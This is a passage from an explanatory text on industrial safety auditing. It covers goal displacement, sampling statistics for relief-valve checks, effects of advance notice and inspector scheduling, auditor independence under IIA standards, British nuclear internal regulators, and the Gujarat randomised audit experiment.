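The corrective actions that audit reports call for are a good guide to what the auditors paid attention to. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae studied 327 of them in *Audit masquerade* (2024), whose subtitle says that audits "provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Bateman, in the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarises Hutchinson's research as showing that audits missed the weak signals that warn of disaster, and so served more to comfort than to find serious problems.

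There is little comparable research, and corrective actions are an imperfect measure. They record only what auditors found wrong, so they would not show that an auditor had tested twenty sensors and found them all in order. Some changes to documents also matter much more than minor work on physical hazards, such as replacing a cracked paving stone. Correcting an instruction that gives the wrong alarm setting, for example, might prevent an explosion.

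Still, a company can learn something by sorting its corrective actions into those that change a document, those that change equipment or another physical hazard, and those that change how people work. Suppose a refinery's last audit led to forty actions, of which thirty-four updated documents and none concerned a critical control. Either the critical controls were in excellent condition or the auditors hardly looked at them. The auditors' notes should show which, and if they don't, the owner has no reason to assume the controls were in excellent condition.

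### Five categories of failure

An audit can lose its focus on safety even when its scope is well chosen. Blewett and O'Keeffe, in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), examined audits of health and safety management systems in South Australia. They started from failures already familiar in financial and social audits (honest mistakes, fraud, financial interests, and personal relationships between auditor and client) and added five more categories.

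One is a lack of worker participation. At the invented plant, an auditor who spoke only to managers would not hear that operators sometimes wait out the alarm. Another is paperwork produced for the sake of the audit. A third, called goal displacement, occurs when people pursue the audit score instead of the safety it was meant to represent. A fourth is confusion about the audit criteria, which is a particular risk in safety auditing because people often disagree about what an audit should measure. The last is a lack of independence and skill among auditors.

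Blewett and O'Keeffe conclude that health and safety audits have become a ritual rather than a way to make workplaces healthier and safer, and that people should at least treat them with caution. Their categories of audit failure concern workplace health and safety in general rather than major accidents, and can't be used to judge how often audits fail. But most of the categories would apply equally to an audit of relief valves, and confusion about criteria is the only one that a better scope would clearly reduce.

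### Scores and bonuses

A numerical example shows goal displacement most easily. Suppose an audit has 100 questions worth one point each, and a plant manager earns a bonus for a score of 90. The plant scores 86, losing thirteen points for missing signatures and out-of-date documents and one because the relief valve is too small. The manager can reach 90 in an afternoon by getting four signatures. Fitting a larger relief valve would add only one point and shut down the plant for weeks. If he completes all the paperwork and leaves the valve alone, the plant scores 99, but the vessel is as likely to burst as before.

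He doesn't have to be dishonest to do this. A signature and a relief valve count equally toward the score, and the bonus gives him a reason to choose whichever is cheaper. Allford reports that rewards for individuals and sites do depend on audit results, and that arguments about the score then get in the way of learning. Allford also notes that new site managers increasingly ask for an audit when they take over. This may give them a baseline for their own performance, so some might even prefer a low first score.

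Stronger pressure can lead to lying. *A case of collective lying* (2024) studies how deceit becomes entrenched in an organisation, including the role of bonus arrangements, operational systems, managers' daily instructions and regulation. It argues that once people routinely lie about meeting particular goals, the practice is very difficult to uncover or stop. Auditors who rely on records would then be relying on false information.

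Scoring can be useful because a company with forty sites needs some way to compare them, and managers may ignore a long report without a number. Chaplin and Hale studied a petrochemical company and, according to Le Coze and Dupré, were fairly positive about a widely used scheme, the International Safety Rating System. But they thought it suited organisations used to paperwork and was less likely to work where people must constantly improvise. A company that wants to keep a score could leave critical controls out of the total and report each one separately, so that signatures can't make up for an undersized valve. It should also stop paying bonuses for the score, because they give managers a reason to hide problems.

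### Work reshaped for auditors

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can change the work itself as well as managers' priorities. An auditor can't easily judge something as complicated as whether a hospital treats patients well or a company controls its pollution. It is easier to check a management system with documents and records, so organisations build such systems and auditors certify them. Power thought this could continue "regardless of demonstrable effectiveness". The auditors then give assurance about the system, but little about what the organisation actually does.

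People in hazardous work describe something similar to what Power described in finance, medicine and the environment. A safety researcher who studied Norwegian shipping and fish farming coined the word "auditism" for workplaces where the idea of audits shapes how people organise, do and talk about their work. Regulations there require each company to fit its safety management system to its own activities, but also to make the system easy to audit, and these demands often conflict. Many shipping companies buy a standard system that is sure to satisfy auditors, and crews end up with procedures that don't fit their vessels. One captain complained that paperwork took time he should have spent being a good sailor. Fear of blame also leads to more written procedures, because managers expect trouble if something goes wrong during a task that didn't have one.

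A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, discusses "safety clutter", a term from Rae and colleagues for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make operational work safer. In *Safety Audits Differently*, Hummerdal reports a related worry among practitioners that audits may encourage people to make work look acceptable rather than improve it. An auditor who sees only this appearance will think the site is doing well.

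Much of this evidence comes from interviews, and people's dislike of a form doesn't prove that the form is useless. A checklist that annoys an experienced captain may help a new one. But auditors can reduce the problem by using records that the work produces anyway, such as a ship's engine log and satellite positions, or the alarm and valve logs at the invented plant. These records take up no staff time and are harder to tidy up for an audit than a binder of signatures.

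### Does auditing suit complex organisations?

Le Coze and Dupré make a more fundamental objection. In 2004, after an accident investigation, French regulators asked why nobody did this kind of investigation before accidents. Le Coze and Dupré answer that audits and accident investigations treat an organisation in incompatible ways.

An investigator explains a disaster by showing how its many contributing factors affected each other. Le Coze and Dupré give the example of the Macondo well, which the Deepwater Horizon was drilling when it exploded. To understand that accident, an investigator has to know about the geology and the gas, the failed barriers, the displays the crew were watching, the relations between several companies under time and cost pressure, and a regulator with conflicting aims. They argue that an auditor instead goes through the items of a safety management system one by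 one, checking the procedures and records for each. They call this the "drawer effect", because the auditor examines training, maintenance and contractor management like separate drawers and doesn't see how they affect each other.

They saw this at one site of an international company, where teams of two or three trained auditors visited for two or three days at a time. The researchers spent several days there observing and interviewing. They found that a new director made decisions differently from the previous one, and that a younger process engineer had replaced an experienced safety manager. Policies on subcontractors, training and recruitment had also changed, and staff sometimes had to adapt procedures under pressure to produce. None of this appeared in the audits, which head office was using to rank its sites.

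Le Coze and Dupré find the same way of thinking at the oil company Total. After four accidents killed five people in 2009, the company inspected 13 of its French sites and published a summary of the results. The summary presents rules and procedures as a structure nobody should depart from. Le Coze and Dupré object that it leaves out how people constantly have to cope with situations the rules don't fit.

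It isn't clear how much safer a company would be if its auditors noticed such things. Le Coze and Dupré themselves quote the psychologist Nick Pidgeon's observation that the background conditions found in disasters would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not. Most large sites have had a new director, a change of contractors or a hurried month. The board learns little from a list of these conditions unless the report also describes their effect on the controls. Le Coze and Dupré also don't show that their account of the site would have predicted an accident better than the audits did.

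Defenders of auditing can reply that somebody still has to check documents and compliance. Auditors at BP's Carson refinery compared records with a rule and found hundreds of relief valves overdue for inspection, which was a problem however complex the refinery was. Improvisation can also be dangerous, as it was when people on Piper Alpha departed from the permit procedure.

The objection also applies to some audits more than others. Le Coze and Dupré criticise audits of safety management systems, but they accept that an audit can help with process safety if it covers the technology and the auditors understand the plant. The site staff they interviewed often preferred "cross auditing", in which someone with a similar job elsewhere in the company does the audit and goes straight to the important equipment. Allford also cites process safety writers who want to give audits a new purpose or combine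 them with other methods, rather than abandon them.

Auditing critical controls answers much of the objection, because the 9-bar alarm can't pass unless the sensor, the screen, the operator and the rate at which pressure rises all fit together. Auditors can also ask what has changed since the last audit and follow each change to the controls it affects. At the invented plant, tracing the increase in throughput would lead them to both the undersized relief valve and the two minutes the operator lacks. A new contractor or a cut in night staff deserves the same treatment. This still won't tell the auditors much about rivalries between managers or the company's market position. To understand those, they would need more time and probably a sociologist's help.

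### Problems that no scope can reach

A list of critical controls can cover only the catastrophes that people have identified. If nobody has realised that a vessel can fail in a certain way, there will be no control against that failure for auditors to check. They may still be able to see that nobody has looked for such failures. At Longford, an auditor could have reported that the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) was missing, but only the study itself, or luck, could have revealed the danger of the cold heat exchanger.

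Expert reviewers face the same difficulty. Industry peers had given the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio their highest rating before a near miss in which, by one account, the plant came within three-eighths of an inch of a loss-of-coolant accident. Le Coze and Dupré suggest that the reviewers may have lacked time or expertise, may not have recognised that part of the plant as critical, or may have had an idea of plant safety that was unsuited to finding the problem. More time or better engineers would have helped with some of these shortcomings, but if the reviewers had the wrong idea of safety, a longer visit might only have made them more confident.

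Some dangers arise from combinations that nobody has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that in certain complex, tightly connected systems such accidents will happen from time to time despite every precaution. Other researchers dispute this, and many accidents look preventable afterwards. Even so, nobody understands every interaction in a refinery, so nobody can write an audit scope that covers them all.

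Auditors can leave some of their time unplanned and use it to ask operators what worries them, which may reveal a hazard that the engineers missed. They can also begin the report with a list of the catastrophes they considered, so that a reader who knows of another will see that nobody checked for it.

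## Sampling the work in the field

An audit team with a list of critical controls still has to choose which ones to examine. The invented chemical plant has 200 relief valves, and the auditors can take down and test 20 in a week. Even good auditors will miss any faults in the valves they don't examine. They also have to choose which tasks to watch, which shifts to visit and whom to interview.

### Random, risk-based or the auditor's choice

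Auditors who sample at random give every valve the same chance of selection, for instance by numbering the valves and having a computer pick 20. Nobody at the plant can predict or influence the selection, and the auditors can calculate what a clean result implies about the 180 valves they didn't check. But the sample might include several valves on water tanks and miss the one on the flammable gas vessel.

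In risk-based sampling, auditors concentrate on places where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 40 of the plant's 200 valves handle corrosive gas, and the team uses all 20 tests on them. If eight of the ten faulty valves are among those 40, the team has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the team is wrong about corrosion and all ten are among the other 160, it will find none.

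The third option is to let auditors choose what to check as they go. An experienced auditor may notice fresh paint over a rusted bolt, which no sampling plan would have told her to look for. Allford describes two biases that can distort these choices. Frequency bias is the assumption that one's own experience is typical, as when an auditor concentrates on the questions that the last few sites did badly on. Selectivity bias is the tendency to notice whatever is loud, bright, recent or in plain view. An auditor may notice a hissing pipe but miss a relief valve that has stuck shut, because the valve makes no noise.

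The European Process Safety Centre's survey, which Allford reports, covered only large multinational companies. All of them used a risk-based approach to decide broadly what to audit. Most let the audit team choose which equipment to inspect, which activities to watch and whom to interview. Some gave their auditors a sampling plan in advance, and the rest sampled purely at random. Companies that leave the choice to their auditors can't use the formulas below to work out how much they are likely to miss.

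Staffing affects these choices too. Some companies relied entirely on their own people from other sites. The others usually added one outsider to an internal team, though one used mainly external auditors supported by internal specialists. Internal auditors tend to know where the trouble spots are, but they may share the site's weaknesses. In international teams, language can make it hard to check whether a site obeys local law, because the auditor has to compare the law with what people do and may learn about both through several people speaking different languages. Just over half the companies formally compared their auditing with their peers', which Allford thinks may counteract insularity.

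Some programmes combine random selection with the inspector's choice. For the 2016 fiscal year, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had its offices in Honolulu, Oakland and San Diego pick port areas at random for cargo-handling inspections. Within each area, the inspecting officer decided which employer to visit first.

The plant's auditors could do something similar with their 20 tests. They might test the five valves that guard against the worst releases, draw ten at random from the remaining 195, and keep five tests for anything that looks odd on the day. They should report the three sets of results separately, because only the random checks support a general statement about valves that nobody tested. Even that statement would be weak, because if 5% of the valves are faulty, ten random checks have only about a 40% chance of including a faulty one.

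### How much a random sample can find

Suppose a proportion p of the valves is faulty and an auditor makes n independent random checks. Each check has a 1 − p chance of finding a sound valve, so the chance that all n checks find sound valves is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one faulty valve is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten of the 200 valves are faulty, p is 5%. With 20 checks, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This is slightly too high, because the formula allows the auditor to pick the same valve twice. Without repeats, the chance is 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181, or about 34%. So about one audit in three would miss all ten faulty relief valves.

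If only one of 200 valves is faulty, a random sample of 20 misses it 90% of the time. The auditor would have to test 190 valves to have a 95% chance of catching it. When the failure of one particular valve could cause a catastrophe, she should test that valve rather than rely on a random sample to include it.

An auditor can also use the formula to work out how many checks she needs. To rule out a defect rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence, she needs to check enough valves that, if 5% were faulty, the chance of finding no faults would be at most 5%. Since 0.95^58 is about 5.1% and 0.95^59 is about 4.8%, she needs 59 clean checks. At a plant with 200 valves, 51 are enough, because any faulty valves make up a larger share of those left after each clean check.

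Under the rule of three, if n random checks find no defects, the upper limit on the defect rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. To derive this, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, the limit is about 1%. After 20, the rule gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. At the plant, a clean sample of 20 can't rule out as many as 26 faulty valves at 95% confidence.

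A 95% confidence level describes how reliable the sampling method is, not the chance that the plant is sound. That chance also depends on what people knew about the plant before the sampling.

These figures also hold only if the auditor recognises every faulty valve she examines. If she only reads the tags and looks for rust, she might recognise half. When 5% of the valves are faulty, her chance of finding at least one fault in 59 checks would then drop from 95% to 78%.

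### When the formulas don't apply

Faults often share a cause, such as a bad batch of springs or a contractor who misread the instructions. Suppose the plant has ten units with 20 valves each, and all ten faulty valves are in one unit. A random draw of 20 from the full list of 200 still misses them 34% of the time. If the auditors save walking by picking two units at random and testing ten valves in each, they have an 80% chance of never entering the bad unit. Their 20 checks aren't independent, since ten sound valves in one unit reveal little about the others. If they instead test two randomly chosen valves in every unit, the chance of missing the problem drops to 24%.

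The formulas also fail if the site picks the sample. A manager who wants to hide something will offer valves with fresh certificates. Even an honest manager may offer valves that people can reach without scaffolding, and those are also the easiest to maintain. If all ten faulty valves are among 40 that are hard to reach, auditors could test the other 160 and find no faults.

Sampling from the plant's own register can cause the same problem, because a valve missing from the register cannot be selected. Auditors can check the register against engineering drawings, or follow a few pipes from end to end and see whether every valve they pass is listed. If site staff say a chosen valve is unavailable, the auditors should record the reason and draw the replacement themselves.

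Some of the most dangerous work happens so rarely that a short visit is likely to miss it. Allford notes that sites are rarely arranged for the auditor's convenience, and that start-ups, shutdowns and access to shift workers are particular difficulties. If a unit starts up three times a year and each start-up takes a day, a five-day audit at a random time has about a 4% chance of coinciding with one. At Texas City, an auditor could have learned from past records that liquid levels had been abnormally high in almost every start-up of the unit for five years. Auditors can also schedule a visit during a planned start-up.

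If there is no work to watch and no recent record of it, auditors should report that they don't know. The *National Self Insurer WHS Audit Tool* (2014), from Comcare, an Australian government workplace safety authority, tells auditors to mark a criterion "not able to be verified" when the site has a procedure but uses it so rarely that no recent evidence exists. Without such a rating, a well-written start-up procedure that nobody has used for two years could easily pass. The tool also requires evidence that a system has been running for at least three months before auditors accept that it conforms.

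Night work is easier to sample, but auditors have to be on site at night. A plant with three shifts a day has 21 shifts a week, and auditors who work office hours from Monday to Friday see five of them. The other 16 may have fewer operators and no engineer on site. On Piper Alpha, the evening shift started the pump without its relief valve.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Advance notice gives a site time to change what auditors will see. In Las Vegas, a health inspector often visits more than one restaurant in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall on a single trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, measured the effect of these short warnings by comparing each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later. The data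 covered 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants from 2014 to 2020.

When a restaurant was inspected first, inspectors gave it 21% more demerits and recorded 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. A simple comparison of first and later inspections puts the difference in demerits at 46%, but it doesn't account for the possibility that worse restaurants tend to be inspected first. Makofske's tests largely ruled out other explanations, such as tired inspectors. The effect was concentrated in violations that staff can correct quickly.

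A chemical plant would probably show the same pattern. A crew told about an audit the day before can put back a missing padlock, but it can't replace an undersized relief valve. Advance notice therefore hides bad habits and poor housekeeping much more than it hides design faults.

Hospitals have more time to prepare for the surveys that decide their accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes a hospital whose performance rose steeply before a survey, dropped immediately afterwards and then levelled off, though some of the benefit remained. In *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research reporting that hospitals may put their most compliant staff on duty, distract surveyors from problem areas, befriend them, or arrange the timetable so that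 they don't see certain things.

A randomised trial in Denmark did not find that surprise visits uncover more than announced ones. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones, and found no difference between the groups in how well the hospitals met the performance indicators.

The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest difference. Its result may also be compatible with Makofske's if the surveyors mostly checked things that a hospital can't change in a few days. Even so, the trial is a reason not to expect much from surprise alone. Since July 2023, Australia has required hospitals to be assessed at about 48 hours' notice, but Scanlan and colleagues found little evidence on whether short-notice assessment works. They are now collecting data at two Queensland hospitals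 before and after each hospital's first short-notice assessment.

After the European Process Safety Centre published its revised report on auditing in 2012, its members shared the sizes of their audit teams. One company, which Allford calls company E, gave 24 hours' notice of its "unannounced" audits. It was also the only company that did not always audit in teams. Allford counts unannounced and short-notice audits among the encouraging signs in the industry.

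With a day's notice, a plant can put a missing padlock in place before the auditors arrive. But a complete surprise is awkward at a plant where visitors need escorts and a valve test may require a shutdown. Auditors can instead announce the week of their visit without saying which valves they will pick or which night they will visit the control room.

### How an inspector's schedule changes the results

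The time of day and the previous visit can also affect what an inspector records. Ibanez and Toffel studied this in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), using food safety inspections in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. Their data included the start and end times of 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors between 2007 and 2015. They learned from interviews that inspectors had little freedom to choose the order of their visits, because managers told them to go by due dates and group nearby businesses together.

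The statistical model compared visits by the same inspector to the same business, so that strict inspectors and dirty kitchens would not distort the results. It also adjusted for factors such as the inspector's experience and whether the visit was at lunchtime. Inspectors recorded an average of 2.4 violations per inspection, and the table shows how that number changed.

| Circumstance | All violations | Critical violations | Less serious violations |
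|---|---|---|---|
| Each hour already spent inspecting that day | 3.7% fewer | 2.9% fewer | 4.3% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.0% fewer | no clear effect | 6.3% fewer |
| Each additional violation at the previous business | 1.7% more | 1.9% more | 1.6% more |
| Previous business clearly worse than at its own last inspection | 8.2% more | 7.6% more | 8.2% more |

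At these rates, an inspector who has already spent four hours inspecting records about 14% fewer violations than she would have first thing in the morning. The evidence is weaker for critical violations than for the total. Visits at risk of running late were 4.3% shorter, but inspectors recorded violations at about the same pace, so Ibanez and Toffel think the inspectors were hurrying to get home rather than tired. Finding a business in worse condition than before made inspectors stricter at the next one, but finding an improvement did not make them more lenient.

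Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors don't record violations that aren't there, and the inspectors they interviewed confirmed this. A lower count then means that the inspector missed something or let it go. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would record 11% more violations if the carry-over from bad sites were twice as strong and the effects of the working day disappeared. This best-case figure comes from their model, and no health department tested it.

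Refinery auditors get tired and have to leave on time, as restaurant inspectors do, although they work in a team for a week rather than alone for an hour. Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Tweaking Food Safety Inspectors’ Schedules May Boost Safety* reports the study's advice to limit daily inspections and visit the highest-risk places early. An audit team can apply this by examining critical controls in the morning and leaving training records for late afternoon.

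An inspector's familiarity with a site seems to matter at least as much as the schedule. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than repeat inspectors did on their second visit. Ibanez and Toffel also estimate that inspectors record about 11% fewer violations at places they have visited before. Returning inspectors may look mainly where they found problems last time, but restaurants may also learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix it. An audit team can guard against both by including someone who has never seen the site.

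### Checking the same task in several ways

Even a well-chosen sample can mislead an auditor who relies on one kind of evidence. Records cover many occasions, but people can fill them in after the work is done. An auditor who watches a task sees what happens, but she sees it only once, and the workers know she is there. Interviews can explain why people depart from a rule, though the person answering may be protecting himself or a colleague. Auditors learn more when they apply all three methods to the same task.

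Suppose the plant requires two people to check that the valves on either side of a pump are shut and locked, and to sign a permit, before a mechanic opens the pump. The auditor picks ten pump repairs at random from the storeroom's list of spare parts issued, then looks for the permit for each repair. She doesn't pick them from the permit file because it would not include a repair done without a permit. She finds permits for nine of the ten repairs, each with two signatures.

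*The Gap between Individual Perception and Compliance* describes a similar check on surgical safety checklists at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Auditors compared the number of completed forms with the number of operations in the hospital's electronic records. They also rated a checklist incomplete if staff had left even one item blank.

The plant's auditor next compares the permits with the gate log. For three of the nine jobs, all done at night, the second person had already left the site by the time written beside his signature. She then talks to a night mechanic alone and asks him to describe the last pump he opened, because asking whether he follows the rule would invite him to say yes. He says only one operator works nights, so the day supervisor signs in the morning.

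She watches a repair on the day shift, and two people check the valves as the rule requires. This shows that the day crew knows how to do the job and has enough people for it, but it doesn't contradict the mechanic's account. If she had only watched that repair, she would have recorded a pass, and if she had only read the permits, she would have reported one missing form. With the gate log and the interview, she can report that some night shifts skip the second check because too few people are on duty.

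Agreement between sources can also mislead. If the site has asked everyone to reread the procedure before the audit, workers may just repeat it when interviewed. The auditor can test for this by asking about details the procedure doesn't cover, such as where the mechanic found the locks or what he did when one was missing.

She should also write down how she chose the ten repairs and where she found each piece of evidence. Comcare expects audit records to be detailed enough for another auditor to find and independently verify the evidence. She doesn't need to name the mechanic in her report, since this kind of audit isn't meant to assess individuals. If she tells him so at the start of the interview, he has less reason to recite the rule.

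## Auditor independence and the handling of findings

The auditor at the invented chemical plant has learned that some night shifts open pumps without the required second check, because only one operator is on duty. Suppose the plant manager chose that staffing level two years ago to save money. If he can cut the auditor's budget, remove the finding from her report or declare the problem solved, her careful sampling may achieve nothing. Her independence depends on who holds powers like these, and anyone relying on her report can check who holds each one.

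### Who holds power over the audit

| Power | How someone can misuse it | What a reader can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the auditor | The site picks someone known to be lenient | Who approved the appointment, and why the last auditor left |
| Pay and promotion | The auditor's next job depends on a manager she criticises | Who decides her bonus, and where former auditors work now |
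| Setting the scope | Managers leave out the unit that worries them | Earlier drafts of the scope, and who changed them |
| Controlling access | The site delays records or offers only day-shift staff for interview | A list of requests that the site refused or answered late |
| Editing the report | The wording gets milder between draft and final version | The draft as the auditors first sent it |
| Receiving the report | The board sees only a summary that managers wrote | The distribution list, and whether the board got the full text |
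| Closing findings | The person responsible for the problem declares it solved | Who approved the closure, and what they went to look at |

An auditor can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. An auditor from an outside firm doesn't depend on the plant manager for promotion, but if the manager hired her, he can hire someone else next year. An auditor employed by the company may report to the board but still need the site's permission to enter the control room at night. The general manager who gave a reassuring summary of the Longford audit had another of these powers, control over what others heard about it.

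Managers need some say in an audit because auditors make mistakes, so the plant manager should see the draft report. For example, an auditor might conclude from the gate log that the second operator was absent, when he was on site and left by the rear gate, which the log doesn't cover. If the manager points this out, the auditor should check it and correct the report if he is right. If they still disagree, she can print his objection beside her finding, but she should have the final say over how the finding is worded.

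### Independence of thought

An auditor under no pressure can still share the blind spots of the people she audits. Suppose she trained as an engineer in the same company, where everyone learned that the designers settle the size of a relief valve when they build the plant. She will check test dates and locks but won't think to ask whether the valve is still big enough after an increase in throughput. A second auditor with the same training would probably miss it too. The Baker Panel had a similar concern when it criticised BP for drawing nearly all of its auditors from within the company.

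The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require "professional skepticism", which includes seeking more evidence when a statement might be incomplete, inconsistent or misleading. This helps when a manager says something doubtful, but it helps less with an assumption that everyone shares, because people may never state it.

A company can look for signs that its auditors think independently, which an organisation chart won't show. One sign is how many of their serious findings, over several years and many sites, were new to the managers who received them. If the managers already knew about nearly all of them, the auditors may be looking at the plants the same way the managers do. The company can also add someone with a different background to the audit team. A former airline pilot, used to timed emergency drills, might ask how long an operator takes to respond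 to the 9-bar alarm.

### Insiders and outsiders

Hiring an auditor who has never seen a site is the easiest way to avoid ties to it, but she will know less about where to look. At the invented plant, an outsider might accept a tour of the tidiest units during the day shift. She might not know that the storeroom records list every spare part issued or that the gate log shows who was on site. An insider would know about both, but if she used to work nights alone, she may consider the missing second check normal or hesitate to get a former colleague into trouble.

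In hospitals, internal auditors may be quality officers or professionals from a different department, so that their judgement is independent, according to *Understanding how and why audits work*, a review of 85 papers by Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues (2021). Many of the large companies in the European Process Safety Centre's survey similarly used staff from other sites. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, judging one's own work, but others remain. For example, a surgical nurse who audits the intensive care unit also sends patients there every week, and its staff may audit her the next year.

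A company can divide an audit between insiders and outsiders according to what each does better. Insiders can explain how the plant operates and suggest where problems may be. An outsider can then draw the random sample, interview people alone and decide how serious each finding is. The outsider still needs to understand the technology, because an auditor who can't read a pressure diagram will depend on the site's engineers for her conclusions, even if her contract makes her independent.

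### The internal audit profession's design

The Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards set out in detail how to protect auditors who are employees. They took effect on 9 January 2025, according to riskcompliance.biz's *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025). They require the head of internal audit to answer directly to the board, which authorises their appointment and removal and approves the audit plan and budget. The board should meet the head of audit without managers present at least once a year, preferably every quarter.

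The board and senior managers must also work to give auditors unrestricted access to the records, people and physical property they need. Nobody who was recently responsible for an activity should audit it. If the head of audit temporarily runs another part of the business, an independent third party has to provide assurance on that part during that time and for twelve months afterwards.

The standards list situations that can compromise an audit team's independence, such as managers pressing auditors to suppress or change findings. Slow responses to auditors also count as interference, so a plant manager's three-week delay in handing over the gate log might count. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the audit function is independent and report any incidents that may have weakened that independence.

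Auditors must report every significant risk as a finding, even if managers would rather they didn't. If the two sides disagree about what to do, they follow an agreed procedure for explaining their positions, and each may attach a formal statement to the report.

The design still leaves senior managers with considerable influence over the head of audit's performance review and pay, because the board only gives "input" on both. It also protects the head of audit more than the audit staff. A young engineer on the audit team may be hoping for a job in operations in two years, perhaps under the manager whose plant she is auditing.

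A board and its head of audit can also agree to do without some of these conditions, provided they record their reasons and what they will do instead. In an organisation with no governing body, "board" in the standards can mean the head of the organisation or its senior managers. An auditor there could report to "the board" and still answer to the person whose decisions she examines. Anyone relying on a statement that an audit function follows the standards should therefore ask who acted as the board.

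### Internal regulators at British nuclear sites

British nuclear operators employ "internal regulators", who inspect their own company's sites much as a government inspector would. They walk round the plant, watch work, question staff and report what they find to senior managers and the board. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the government body that licenses and inspects nuclear sites, expects each licence holder to be able to challenge its own decisions.

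EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, calls this function Independent Nuclear Assurance. The assurance staff based at the stations report through their own line of management rather than to the station director. Because they are there all year, they can watch a start-up or a night shift that visiting auditors would probably miss.

Operators also have independent specialists review the safety case before a station makes a change that could seriously affect nuclear safety. These specialists took no part in preparing the safety case, and the change waits until they are satisfied. An ordinary auditor at the invented chemical plant would arrive three years after managers raised throughput, but a reviewer with the power to delay changes could have asked about the size of the relief valve beforehand.

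Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation meet the internal regulators and judge how well they do their job. A station director who ignored the internal regulator would therefore risk the government's inspectors finding out.

Internal regulators are employees, and those who spend years at one power station can come to identify with it. Nuclear engineers who review each other's safety cases may also share assumptions from their training. When a specialist has approved a modification, someone else should audit the result.

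### The Gujarat experiment

Both designs assume that auditors report differently when different people hold power over them. A large experiment in India tested this with environmental auditors.

In 1996, Gujarat's high court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

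Hardly anyone trusted the results. An official told the HKS Case Program (2016), which produces teaching cases at Harvard's Kennedy School, that the regulator had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were falling short but "no proof". Plant owners went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator never did anything with the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the scheme, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of their measurements.

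Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different audit system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They chose about half of the plants at random for the new system and left the others under the old rules. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose their own. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay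 to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The auditors at these plants had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were within it in the re-checks. The auditors were especially likely to report readings just under the limit, as their results for airborne particles show.

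| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How far the share of readings within the limit was higher in audits than in re-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had also reported fewer very low particle readings than the re-checks found, so clean plants got little credit for being clean. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a clean chimney properly.

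The same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. This comparison uses firms that worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, so the result isn't explained by the new system attracting more honest firms. A change in incentives was enough to remove most of the false reports in Gujarat, although some researchers have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

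### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, describes a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which makes the air result sound stronger than it was.

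The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. When the regulator acted against a plant that exceeded a limit by less than half, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases. So honest reports reduced pollution mainly where owners expected a serious penalty.

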